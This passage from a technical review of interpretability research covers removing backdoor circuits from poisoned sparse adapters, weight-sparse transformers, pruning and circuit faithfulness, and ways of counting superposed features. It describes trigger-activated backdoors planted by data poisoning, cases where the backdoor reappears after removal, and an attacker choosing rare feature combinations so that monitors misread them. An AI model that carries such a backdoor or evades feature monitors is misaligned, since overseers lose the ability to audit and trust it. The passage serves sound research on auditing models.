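The same adapters also taught the base models to follow instructions, so removing the backdoor could destroy that ability. A language model scored responses from 1 to 5, and the team calculated how much of the improvement over the base model remained after the removal. The next table gives the medians. At 100%, removing the circuit did no measurable harm, and at 0%, the model scored the same as the base model.

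| Adapter | Improvement kept, dense | Improvement kept, sparse |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b, one layer | 0% | 12% |
| gemma-2-2b, nine layers | 28% | 98% |
| gemma-2-2b, all layers | 102% | 103% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one layer | 1% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine layers | 32% | 103% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all layers | 104% | 102% |

Sparsity made the clearest difference at nine layers, but it did not protect most single-layer adapters. After removal, the sparse nine-layer gemma models averaged 3.06, close to the 3.14 of models trained on the same data without the poisoned examples. The sparse single-layer models averaged 1.66, compared with 2.76 for their clean counterparts.

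The smaller number of units in single-layer adapters does not explain the damage. In the earlier version of the experiment, the team raised the rank of the single-layer gemma adapters to 256, giving them 1,792 units, and these adapters kept a median of 45% of the improvement. Nine-layer adapters of rank 32, with a similar total of 2,016 units, kept about 94% in the two runs where the search found a circuit.

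The results of Masiak and colleagues support the claim that clean removal is most reliable when an adapter is both sparse and distributed across layers, but not their stronger conclusion that it requires both. Dense adapters covering all layers usually kept the improvement too, although one gemma run kept only 21%. All five sparse single-layer adapters for Qwen2.5-7B also kept most of it, and their circuits were considerably smaller than those in the other two models.

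One likely explanation is that a single-layer adapter has to use many of the same units for the backdoor and for ordinary answers. An adapter that covers many layers may have other units that can take over. The dense adapters covering all layers usually followed instructions just as well after losing about half their units, which suggests this kind of redundancy.

Spreading the sparse gemma adapters over more layers increased the median circuit from 100 units in one layer to 300 in nine and 400 in all layers. The circuit's share of the adapter fell only because the total number of units grew faster. An auditor could therefore remove the backdoor more cleanly from the more distributed adapters, but would have more units to explain.

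A higher nominal rank also made the sparse circuits easier to isolate. With nine layers and k fixed at 8, the search found no circuit at rank 8 in any of three runs. At rank 16 it found one, which contained 29.9% of the units. At rank 64 it found a circuit in all three runs, and the median circuit contained 5.0% of the units.

### Planted circuits and redundancy

Nobody knows in advance which units of an ordinary adapter implement a backdoor, so the team also built adapters in which they controlled its location. They used gradient routing, which *Gradient Routing* (2024) defines as masking gradients so that chosen data changes only chosen parts of a network. Triggered examples could update only the first few units in each of 63 weight matrices, while ordinary examples updated every unit.

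With eight reserved units per matrix, the median circuit had 50 units, and 98% of them were in the planted set. The share expected by chance was 12.5%, and adapters trained without routing had 11%. With only two reserved units per matrix, the share fell to 39%, still far above the 3.1% expected by chance. Removing the planted units eliminated the backdoor on all 4,000 held-out prompts in every case.

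Keeping only the planted units preserved the backdoor in just two of eleven adapters, when it should have done so in all of them. But every adapter had a smaller group of planted units that passed both tests. The backdoor worked almost perfectly with the top 10 to 30 planted units and became less reliable as more were added. Evidently, some planted units suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is missing.

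Circuits also differed from one search to the next. In the single-layer gemma adapters, the team repeated the elimination step in random order instead of starting with the weakest units. The median number of units kept rose from 18 to 54, and the final circuits grew from 22% to 61% of the adapter, so the reported size of a circuit depends partly on the search. The groups of units kept under different orders overlapped by only 7–23%, measured as shared units divided by all units in either group.

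A small example shows how several circuits can pass both tests. Suppose the backdoor works if units a and b are both present, or if c and d are. Setting a and c to zero stops it, but a and c alone aren't sufficient to produce it. To pass both tests, a circuit must contain one complete pair and at least one unit from the other, so {a, b, c}, {a, b, d}, {a, c, d} and {b, c, d} all qualify. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't narrow the choice to one, because all four are the same size. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves a similar result for a network with two interchangeable paths.

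Networks without adapters also show this redundancy. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that perfectly reproduced the behaviour of the same small network. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that choose the right name to complete a sentence. They found two, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. Each was 100% accurate on its own, and removing either one from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are more common when a language model's output is uncertain.

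An auditor may not need to find a unique circuit to remove a behaviour, since any group that passes the necessity test is enough. Explaining the mechanism is harder, because a circuit that passes both tests may be only one of several routes to the same output.

### What the search requires

The method works only for someone who knows the trigger, since both the search and the tests use triggered prompts and their harmless counterparts. The classifier built by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues does not need the trigger, but it only flags an adapter as poisoned and does not locate a circuit to remove. Whoever trains the model must also use TopKLoRA from the start, because the method cannot make an ordinary adapter sparse afterward. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, and the only trigger was a fixed tag. A backdoor that responds to a subject or a situation could involve more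 units.

Masiak and colleagues can remove the backdoor but can't describe how it works, because they did not try to interpret individual units. Knowing when a unit is active would not be enough to explain the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied a model with 8 billion parameters that switches from English to French when it reads a trigger. They trained two types of sparse autoencoder, and both had features that detected the trigger perfectly. Removing selected features reduced the switching by up to 79 percentage points with one type, but by at most 6 with the other.

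Passing the necessity test does not guarantee that the backdoor is gone either. Every circuit had passed with no hostile responses on 1,000 prompts, but on 4,000 new prompts the phrase reappeared in 10 of the 75 models, at most three times in each. Some of these may have been ordinary answers, since one prompt asked for a humorous ending to a statement about hating chores. The team could not check because it had not saved the responses.

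## Weight-sparse transformers and their cost in capability

TopKLoRA makes an adapter's activity sparse but leaves most of its weights non-zero. Researchers can also make the weights sparse, so that each part of a network connects to only a few others. Models trained this way have much smaller circuits for simple tasks than equally capable dense models, in which nearly every weight is non-zero. They also take far more compute to train and run. Removing weights from a finished dense model takes much less compute, but in vision models it did not make the circuits simpler.

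### Pruning a finished network

Pruning a network means setting some of its weights or units to zero. Engineers prune to shrink a model, permanently removing weights while trying to keep its accuracy on every kind of input. This does not reveal how many of the model's parts each task uses. Interpretability researchers prune to find a circuit for one chosen task. They switch off everything the task doesn't need and study what remains, leaving the original model intact.

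*Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) was an early test of whether removing weights makes a network easier to interpret. Frankle and Bau repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights from ResNet-50, an image classifier, and retrained it from an early point in its original training. After each round, they compared the activity of 2,048 units with images labelled for objects, scenes, colours and textures. They counted a unit as interpretable if the area where it was most active overlapped enough with one labelled concept.

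The number of interpretable units stayed level until about 17% of the weights remained, then fell along with accuracy. Removing superfluous weights therefore made the units neither more nor less interpretable. With 11% of the weights left, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units remained so, and about 70% of those still responded to the same concept. A later study, von Rad and Seuffert's *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024), found a correlation of only 0.09 between an automated interpretability score and the share of weights removed.

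Both studies examined units one at a time, whereas *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) compared whole circuits in a vision transformer before and after pruning. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang searched for a small set of nodes (single activations or parts of attention heads) that reproduced the model's own decisions about that class. The table shows the averages for circuits that matched their models equally well.

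| | Dense model | 70% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity of the weights | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Weights in a circuit, compared with the dense model | – | about 3 times fewer | about 9 times fewer |
| Circuit's share of the remaining weights | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Circuit's share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |

The pruned circuits contained fewer weights only because the whole model did, and they contained slightly more nodes. But the weight matrices split much more cleanly into clusters after pruning, so an auditor who looked only at the weights would have wrongly expected the model's decisions to be simpler.

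One obstacle is that a network's skills may not occupy separate parts. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks on puzzles about whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Six basic puzzles used three bits each, and two harder ones each combined three of the basic puzzles. They then removed the neurons that mattered least to one of the harder puzzles, hoping to keep that skill and delete the other.

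Accuracy on the wanted puzzle fell quickly, though brief retraining restored it. But when the team pruned as far as they could and still restore the wanted skill, retraining often brought back part of the unwanted one too. The skills were more entangled in some training runs than in others.

When the team first trained the network further on the wanted puzzle, with a penalty that pushed all the weights of unneeded neurons towards zero, they could prune more neurons and the unwanted skill did not return. This fits Zhang's hypothesis about the vision results, that training can organise a computation around sparsity, while pruning only removes weights from a computation that developed without it.

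### Keeping only the largest weights during training

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, imposed sparsity throughout training. Their models are small transformers that predict Python code. Each training step has two parts:

1. Update the weights as in ordinary training.
2. In each matrix, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.

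The model starts out dense, and the number of non-zero weights falls during the first half of training. A weight at zero still receives updates, so it can become non-zero again if an update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. The training method also allows only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be non-zero.

In a weight-sparse transformer, each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, the running list of numbers that the transformer's layers read and add to. Spreading one concept over many channels would use up scarce connections, so sparsity favors keeping the concept in one place.

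One dense component remains, a table with an entry for every pair of the 2,048 possible tokens. It adjusts the prediction of the next token according to the current one. Without it, the sparse weights would have to store which tokens commonly follow each other. The table has about 4.2 million entries but is easy to describe.

### Circuits for twenty coding tasks

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and another is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

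To find the circuit for a task, the team gave every node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training data (mean ablation). The team learned the switch settings by gradient descent, penalising both errors on the task and the number of nodes left on. A step from off to on has no useful gradient, so they used the slope of a smooth curve instead. They then looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, at which it typically gives the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

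Their main measure of interpretability is the number of edges in the circuit, where an edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. They compared a sparse and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary code. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller on average across the tasks. Ablating these circuits while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

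Counting edges favours sparse models. If a circuit contains 100 neurons that read from 100 channels, a dense model has 10,000 edges between them, while a sparse model has only as many edges as non-zero weights. Zhang's pruned vision models had fewer weights per circuit for this reason.

Drori (2026) replicated the comparison in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counting nodes instead of edges. Drori trained sparse and dense models on simple English stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits for choosing "he" or "she" and for choosing "him" or "her". For predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense models, and the difference was smaller than on the pronoun tasks. The advantage therefore isn't just a product of counting edges, but it depends on the task.

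### How a model closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It takes code in which a string opens with a single or double quotation mark, and it works in two stages.

First, two neurons in the earliest feed-forward layer process the opening quotation mark. One detects quotation marks, and its output is positive for both single and double marks. The other distinguishes the two, with a positive output for a double mark and a negative output for a single one.

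Next, an attention head carries this information to the end of the string. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and copies a value from the tokens whose keys match best. In this circuit the key comes from the detector, so the head attends to the opening mark, and the value comes from the neuron that identifies whether it is single or double. The head outputs a positive number if the opening mark was double and a negative number if it was single, which favours the matching closing mark.

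The query hardly depends on the input. To check this, the team fixed the query at a constant for all the training data, not just this task. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero, so the constant is a good but inexact approximation.

The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues hope that with so few edges, someone could find such a circuit without knowing the task in advance, as an auditor looking for unknown behaviours would need to do.

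### A circuit that predicts errors

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head attends about equally to all the tokens so far and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. A second head predicts two closing brackets if this average is high enough.

This mechanism should fail on long lists. Among 10 tokens, two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. Among 40 tokens, two opening brackets give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a nested list for a flat one. The team found that the full model makes this error. Dense models of similar ability make it too, which suggests that they use a method similar to the sparse model's. Correctly predicting an unexpected failure is stronger evidence for an explanation than a low edge count.

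This circuit was harder to isolate. The team removed some apparently redundant parts by hand and rescaled two activations to compensate. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the explanation have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think this circuit would be difficult to trace without data from the task. They interpreted three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

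### How sparsity and size affect capability

Sparsity reduces capability only if the model's total size stays the same. The effect of each change depends on what else is held fixed.

| Change | Loss on ordinary code | Circuits for the 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer non-zero weights, same total size | worse | smaller |
| Wider model, same number of non-zero weights | better | smaller |
| Longer training | better | generally larger |

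The second row describes what Gao and colleagues call an improvement in the capability-interpretability frontier. A wider model has more places to put the same number of non-zero weights, so it can do anything the narrower one could, with fewer connections per neuron. The third row, which they mention only in an appendix, is less encouraging because the model gets better at prediction but its circuits get larger.

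A wider model with the same number of non-zero weights also takes slightly more bits to write down, because each non-zero weight has more possible positions. When one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, recording the positions takes about 11.4 bits per non-zero weight, and doubling the total number of weights adds about one bit to that. A wider model can therefore have smaller circuits for particular tasks than a narrower one but take more bits to write down in full.

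### The price of sparse training

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero entries break up the blocks. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks, but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose circuits. Training also computes updates for all the weights, including those at zero. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but not close it.

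They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still describe this as challenging. The team that trained the sparse models aims to build interpretable models as capable as OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, and to look in them for patterns that also occur in larger models. They consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way.

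For existing dense models, they suggest training a sparse model as an interpretable stand-in. Learned maps called bridges convert activations between the two models before every attention and feed-forward layer. Training runs hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and pushes their predictions to match the dense model's.

The team tried this on a dense model with four layers. They switched the sparse model's quotation-mark channel from double to single and used a bridge to translate the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the model treat a line ending in "return True" as one that needs a colon, had a weaker effect. These tests show that a readable feature in the sparse model can control a dense model, but not that the dense model computes its answer through the same circuit.

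Gao and colleagues propose saving compute by training bridged models only on important narrow subjects, such as deception. But training on a narrow subject can fail. Michaud and colleagues found that none of 40 networks learned a hard puzzle when trained on it alone, while 27 of 40 learned it when the training data also included the simpler puzzles it was built from. Bridging to a dense model that already has the skill might help the sparse model learn it.

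### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit can also reproduce a model's answers by a method that the model doesn't use. Drori tested this by pruning a model to do a nonsense task, continuing sentences about men with "is" and sentences about women with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes was over 95% accurate, while the real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. The model had no reason to have learned a mechanism for the nonsense task, so pruning had evidently assembled one from the model's parts.

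Drori found similar problems in circuits for real tasks. In one circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly, although it focused on the name in the full model. In others, a node signalled something different after pruning than it did in the full model.

The clearest failure was on sentences with two names, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. Drori pruned the model using only examples where the two people had opposite genders. The full model also did well when the genders were the same, giving the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave that pronoun a probability near zero. They apparently chose the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender, which works on all the examples used for pruning. An auditor who relied on such a circuit would mispredict the model on new inputs.

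These results are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. Drori mostly set removed nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation that Gao and colleagues used. Drori later suspected that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, can also cause errors. When pruning removes most of the signal, normalisation amplifies the rest, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. Zhang limited the amplification for this reason, and notes that pruned circuits can otherwise look smaller than dense ones.

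Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other inputs instead of a fixed average. A fair comparison of sparse and dense models would measure circuit size again with a pruning method that produces circuits that pass such a test.

### Interpreting single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing a task at all. They took one weight at a time from the feed-forward layers and looked for a rule that predicts when it matters:

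1. Set the weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show the surrounding text to a language model, which writes 100 candidate rules as short Python functions.
3. Restore the weight only where a rule applies, and measure how much of the lost performance returns. Then restore it only where the rule does not apply.

A weight passes if its best rule recovers at least 75% of the loss and the opposite rule at most 25%. The rule may apply to no more than half of all tokens, which excludes rules that succeed by covering almost every token. For the stricter result in the last column, the weight must pass reliably on ten new sets of text.

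| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The percentages refer only to non-zero weights, which are about 2% of the total in the sparse model. For every 1,000 positions in a matrix, the sparse model has about 20 non-zero weights, of which two are interpretable and 18 are not. The dense model has about 15 interpretable weights and 985 that are not interpretable. Sparse training leaves far fewer weights unexplained, though it does not increase the number of interpretable ones.

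Dense models are at a disadvantage in this test because each of their many weights has little effect alone, and small effects are hard to separate from noise. A dense model could also have a clear mechanism that no single weight reveals. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in ordinary language models give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. Whole neurons may therefore be a better unit than single weights for auditing dense models.

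Most of the rules check for particular tokens, such as "import" or "from", and few look more than two or three tokens away. In one neuron that responds to numbers, different input weights handle numbers with one, two and three digits. The rules don't describe what a weight contributes, and they can't be used to express an idea such as "inside an open string". The pass rates also vary by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, although the order of the four models stays the same.

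### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

Two results from 2026 suggest that some of the benefits may be available at lower cost. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, kept the weights dense and made the activations sparse. They trained 35 small models on children's stories, varying the width of the feed-forward layers and the number of neurons that can be active at once. The loss approximately followed the formula

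loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width relative to the rest of the model and K is the number of active neurons. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times wider makes up for it.

That figure compares two sparse models, so it understates how much capability is lost relative to a dense model. The team's main sparse model had 8,192 neurons per layer, with 8 active, while the dense model with the same loss had only 1,024 per layer, one-eighth as many. The gain in interpretability was still large. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could predict when the neuron would be active with 87% accuracy in the sparse model and 61% in the dense one, where guessing gives 50%. However, each neuron in the sparse model still connects to every channel. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*,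 Gao argues that the advantage of sparse weights is that they guarantee few interactions between features, which sparse activations do not.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximated a weight matrix of a trained dense model by the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. At equal accuracy, the resulting circuits had fewer connections than those from other methods, including in one matrix of a 27-billion-parameter model. The team replaced all the attention and feed-forward matrices at once only in GPT-2 Small (about 124 million parameters), and had to retrain the non-zero entries to do it.

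However, sparsifying a dense model after training can change how it works. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained existing models further to make their attention sparse. On two tasks in GPT-2, only 40–50% of the most important attention heads were the same before and after, so an explanation of the sparser model may not apply to the original.

### Sparse weights and high rank

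These gains are not evidence that low-rank computations are easier to audit, because sparse matrices can have high rank. Updates from reinforcement learning, for example, are both sparse and high-rank. If one in 1,000 entries of a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix is non-zero and these entries are scattered at random, the matrix has a rank of about 1,600. If about as many non-zero entries were packed into a 64-by-64 block, the matrix could have rank one.

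Yan and colleagues directly separated the effects of sparsity and rank. As controls, they used factorisations that reproduced the original matrix exactly, at full rank, but with dense factors. An example is singular value decomposition, where each direction connects to nearly every input and output. The smaller circuits depended on making the connections sparse, because factoring the matrix was not enough to explain them. An auditor who kept a few singular directions would have few units to examine, but thousands of connections for each.

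### Whether more capable models are harder to explain

In small experiments, more capable networks have often had more interpretable units. Frankle and Bau's pruned networks lost interpretable units at the same point they lost accuracy. When Korznikov and colleagues made their dense models 32 times wider, the loss fell and the accuracy of neuron descriptions rose from 57% to 67%, although each percentage is uncertain by about five points. But the wider model has 32 times as many neurons to describe, so a complete explanation could be longer even if each part is clearer.

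Circuit size on simple tasks can't settle the question either, because the 20 coding tasks don't get harder as the model becomes more capable. A larger model might close strings with a smaller circuit while also acquiring abilities the smaller model lacks, and the score would not include the circuits for those abilities. The tasks also come with examples of the behaviour to be explained, so the researchers already know what to look for.

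In a comment on Gao's forum post about the work, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect that, even on optimistic assumptions, circuits for complex behaviour in capable models would be extremely large, and that people might need automated tools to understand them. They also acknowledge that capable models may perform some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, even if sparse training made every connection visible, the explanation could be too long for an auditor to use.

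## Counting the features in a layer

A full explanation of a model has to cover every feature it represents, so a count of features would roughly indicate how long that explanation must be. A spectrum can't provide the count, because superposition lets a layer represent more features than it has dimensions. In a layer with 512 dimensions, every spectral measure gives 512 or less, even if the layer represents 5,000 features.

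A layer whose activations have rank one can still hold two features. Suppose it stores the strength of one feature as a positive number and that of the other as a negative number, in the same dimension. If the two are rarely active together, a ReLU applied to the number recovers the first, and a ReLU applied to its negative recovers the second. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that as two such features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

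Spectra can also undercount features when the rank is below its limit. If the features in a plane vary independently and by equal amounts, two at right angles give two equal eigenvalues, but so do three at 120 degrees or a thousand spaced evenly around the circle. The participation ratio is 2 in each case.

### The effective feature count

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count the entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary instead, giving more weight to the ones the layer uses most:

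1. Train an SAE on the layer's activations and run it on many inputs.
2. Add up each entry's activation over all the inputs and divide by the total for all entries. This gives the entry's share, pᵢ.
3. Calculate the effective number of features, F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).
4. Divide by the number of neurons, N, to get the degree of superposition, ψ = F/N.

The third step uses the formula for effective rank, with shares of dictionary activity in place of shares of energy. F can exceed N because a dictionary can have more entries than the layer has dimensions. Bereska and colleagues define superposition as a ψ above 1.

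For example, suppose four features have total activations of 8, 4, 2 and 2. Their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.213, and F is 3.36. In a layer with two neurons, ψ is 1.68. If the four totals were equal, F would be 4 and ψ would be 2.

F is better understood as a measure of how diverse the layer's activity is. Bereska and colleagues interpret it as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, but the example shows why this can't be taken literally. If the four features vary independently, reading each of them exactly with a linear probe requires four dimensions, however unequally the layer uses them.

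The weighting is also a problem for auditors, because a hidden behaviour such as a backdoor may depend on a feature that is almost never active and so barely changes the count. If a layer uses 100 features equally and gains one more that accounts for a ten-thousandth of the total activation, F rises only from 100 to 100.06.

### Counts in toy models and in Pythia-70M

To test the method, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks to compress 20 features into five neurons and reconstruct them. The weights of these networks show directly how much the features overlap, so the team used them to calculate a reference value. The count from an SAE, which had access only to the activations, had a correlation of 0.94 with that value. This is good evidence that the SAE step loses little information in small networks, although the reference value is also a measure of superposition and not a known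 number of features.

They then applied the method to Pythia-70M, using existing SAEs. In one of its early feed-forward layers, 21,000 dictionary entries were active at some point, but the effective count was 5,600. The paper also gives a peak of 10,000 effective features for this layer, nearly twice as many, and describes the compression as 20-fold. The 20-fold figure matches the higher count. The model's layers pass on 512 numbers per token, so 10,000 features would be about 20 per dimension, while 5,600 would be about 11. Both counts are many times higher than 512, the most that any spectral measure could register for this layer.

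The number of features grew in the early layers, shrank in the middle ones, and then grew again before a final decline. Feed-forward layers had the most features and attention layers the fewest.

### Changes in training that raise or lower the count

Several experiments by Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network can improve without gaining features. In a network learning modular addition, the feature count dropped sharply when the network began to solve sums it had not seen in training. Small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence showed no superposition. As the team reduced the number of dimensions, the count settled at about 12 features for reversing and 10 for sorting, roughly one per neuron. Reducing the dimensions further made the networks fail. Such tasks probably need most of their features on every input, and features that are always active together interfere too much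 to share dimensions.

Spreading each feature over more neurons can even reduce the number of features to explain. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, so a network has to store information redundantly to keep it. Dropout lowered the effective number of features by up to half. Bereska and colleagues suggest that storing each feature redundantly left room for fewer features.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, raised the feature count in some cases and lowered it in others. In two-class image classifiers, the count as much as doubled. In ten-class classifiers it fell by up to 60%, except in wide networks, where it rose. In ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, the count fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deepest ones. Researchers often find adversarially trained networks easier to interpret, so these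 results are evidence against treating the feature count as a direct measure of how hard a network is to understand.

### How the count depends on the autoencoder

The count depends on the SAE's settings as well as on the network. Bereska and colleagues compare the problem to measuring a coastline, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter. They tested networks with 64 hidden neurons, using dictionaries from half to 16 times that size. With a strong enough penalty on activity, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty ten times weaker, the count kept rising because the SAE split single features into ever finer ones. A very strong penalty made the SAE suppress real features.

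They also warn that retraining an SAE from a different random starting point may give a different count for the same network, so they recommend comparing counts only between networks measured with the same settings. Good scores on standard tests also do not guarantee that an SAE has found the network's own features. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests.

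In principle, description length could determine the right dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) assumes that activations are sums of at most K entries from a true dictionary and that every combination of features occurs. It proves that a dictionary with one fewer entry can still describe every activation perfectly only if it uses twice as many entries for some input.

Removing an entry can therefore greatly increase the number of bits needed to describe an activation. Specifying which 10 of 10,000 entries are active takes about 111 bits, while specifying which 20 of 9,999 are active takes about 205. A count based on this trade-off would not depend on an arbitrary penalty, but trained SAEs never reconstruct activations perfectly, and real text does not contain every combination of features.

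### How many features fit in a layer

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) ask how wide a layer must be to hold m features if at most k are active at once. They separate storing features from reading them. A layer stores features linearly if its activation is a sum z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ is its direction. The features are linearly accessible if each has a probe, a vector bᵢ whose inner product with the activation is close to zᵢ.

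A probe's error comes from the other active features. Feature j adds zⱼ times the inner product of bᵢ and aⱼ to the reading for feature i. If all these inner products are smaller than ε/k and no feature is stronger than 1, the error stays below ε. Random directions in d dimensions have inner products of about 1/√d, so a wide enough layer meets the condition. Garg and colleagues prove that a width proportional to k² log m is enough for a given ε, and that no arrangement works with a much smaller width. A nonlinear decoder needs a width of only about k log(m/k).

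The factor of k² comes from requiring the probes to work for every combination of active features, including those whose errors all have the same sign. In most combinations, positive and negative errors partly cancel. Vompa (2026) shows in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that, for any one combination, randomly chosen directions will very probably work if the width is proportional to k log m.

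The table lists the widths obtained by applying both arguments to random directions. These widths are large enough to keep every reading within 0.5 of the true value with 99% probability, though smaller widths might also work.

| Features stored | Active at once | Width for one given combination | Width for every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 1,300 | 22,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,500 | 26,000 |
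| 100,000 | 20 | 2,700 | 88,000 |

Storing ten times as many features takes only about 15% more width, while doubling the number active at once takes two to four times the width. A layer's width, and therefore its rank, is a very poor guide to how many features it could hold.

The gap between the last two columns matters for audits. A monitor that reads features from ordinary conversations can rely on errors cancelling, but a guarantee has to cover every combination of features, including rare ones that an attacker might choose because their errors add up.

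Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an activation function to a linear probe doesn't greatly increase the number of features it can read. The encoder of an ordinary SAE is a probe of this kind. Vompa points out that transformers can in theory decode features better by working step by step, so a model could pack in features that its later layers can read but an SAE cannot. The theory doesn't show whether trained models do this.

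However, Garg and colleagues construct features that can be read accurately even though their directions are strongly correlated with one another. Each probe only has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features.

### Superposition and falling loss

Larger models might perform better because they represent more features or because they represent the same ones more cleanly. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) reproduced both cases in a toy model that compresses many features of unequal frequency into m dimensions.

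With weak superposition, the model stores the most common features separately and leaves out the rest. Its loss comes from the features it leaves out, so a wider model improves by representing more of them. With strong superposition, the model represents nearly all the features from the start, and its loss comes from their overlaps. When there are many more feature directions than the model's m dimensions, even the best arrangement leaves typical overlaps of about 1/√m. Errors grow with the square of the overlap, so the loss falls in proportion to 1/m as the model gets wider, even if it represents no more features.

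The team then tested four families of language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and found the strong kind of superposition. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width would remove nearly half of that part.

This gives some support to the idea that a model can become more capable without there being more things to explain. The support is limited because the tokenizer fixes the vocabulary, so a wider model can't add tokens, but more abstract features could still increase in number. The toy model also leaves out the transformer's layers and whatever they compute. Liu, Liu and Gore expect those layers to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mainly made models deeper instead of wider.

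Their results also suggest that training for capability favours overlap between features. Among toy models of the same width, those with stronger superposition had lower loss, and the team proposes encouraging superposition to make smaller models perform like larger ones. Doing so would work against efforts to make models easier to interpret, such as weight-sparse training.

### Concepts in the weak directions

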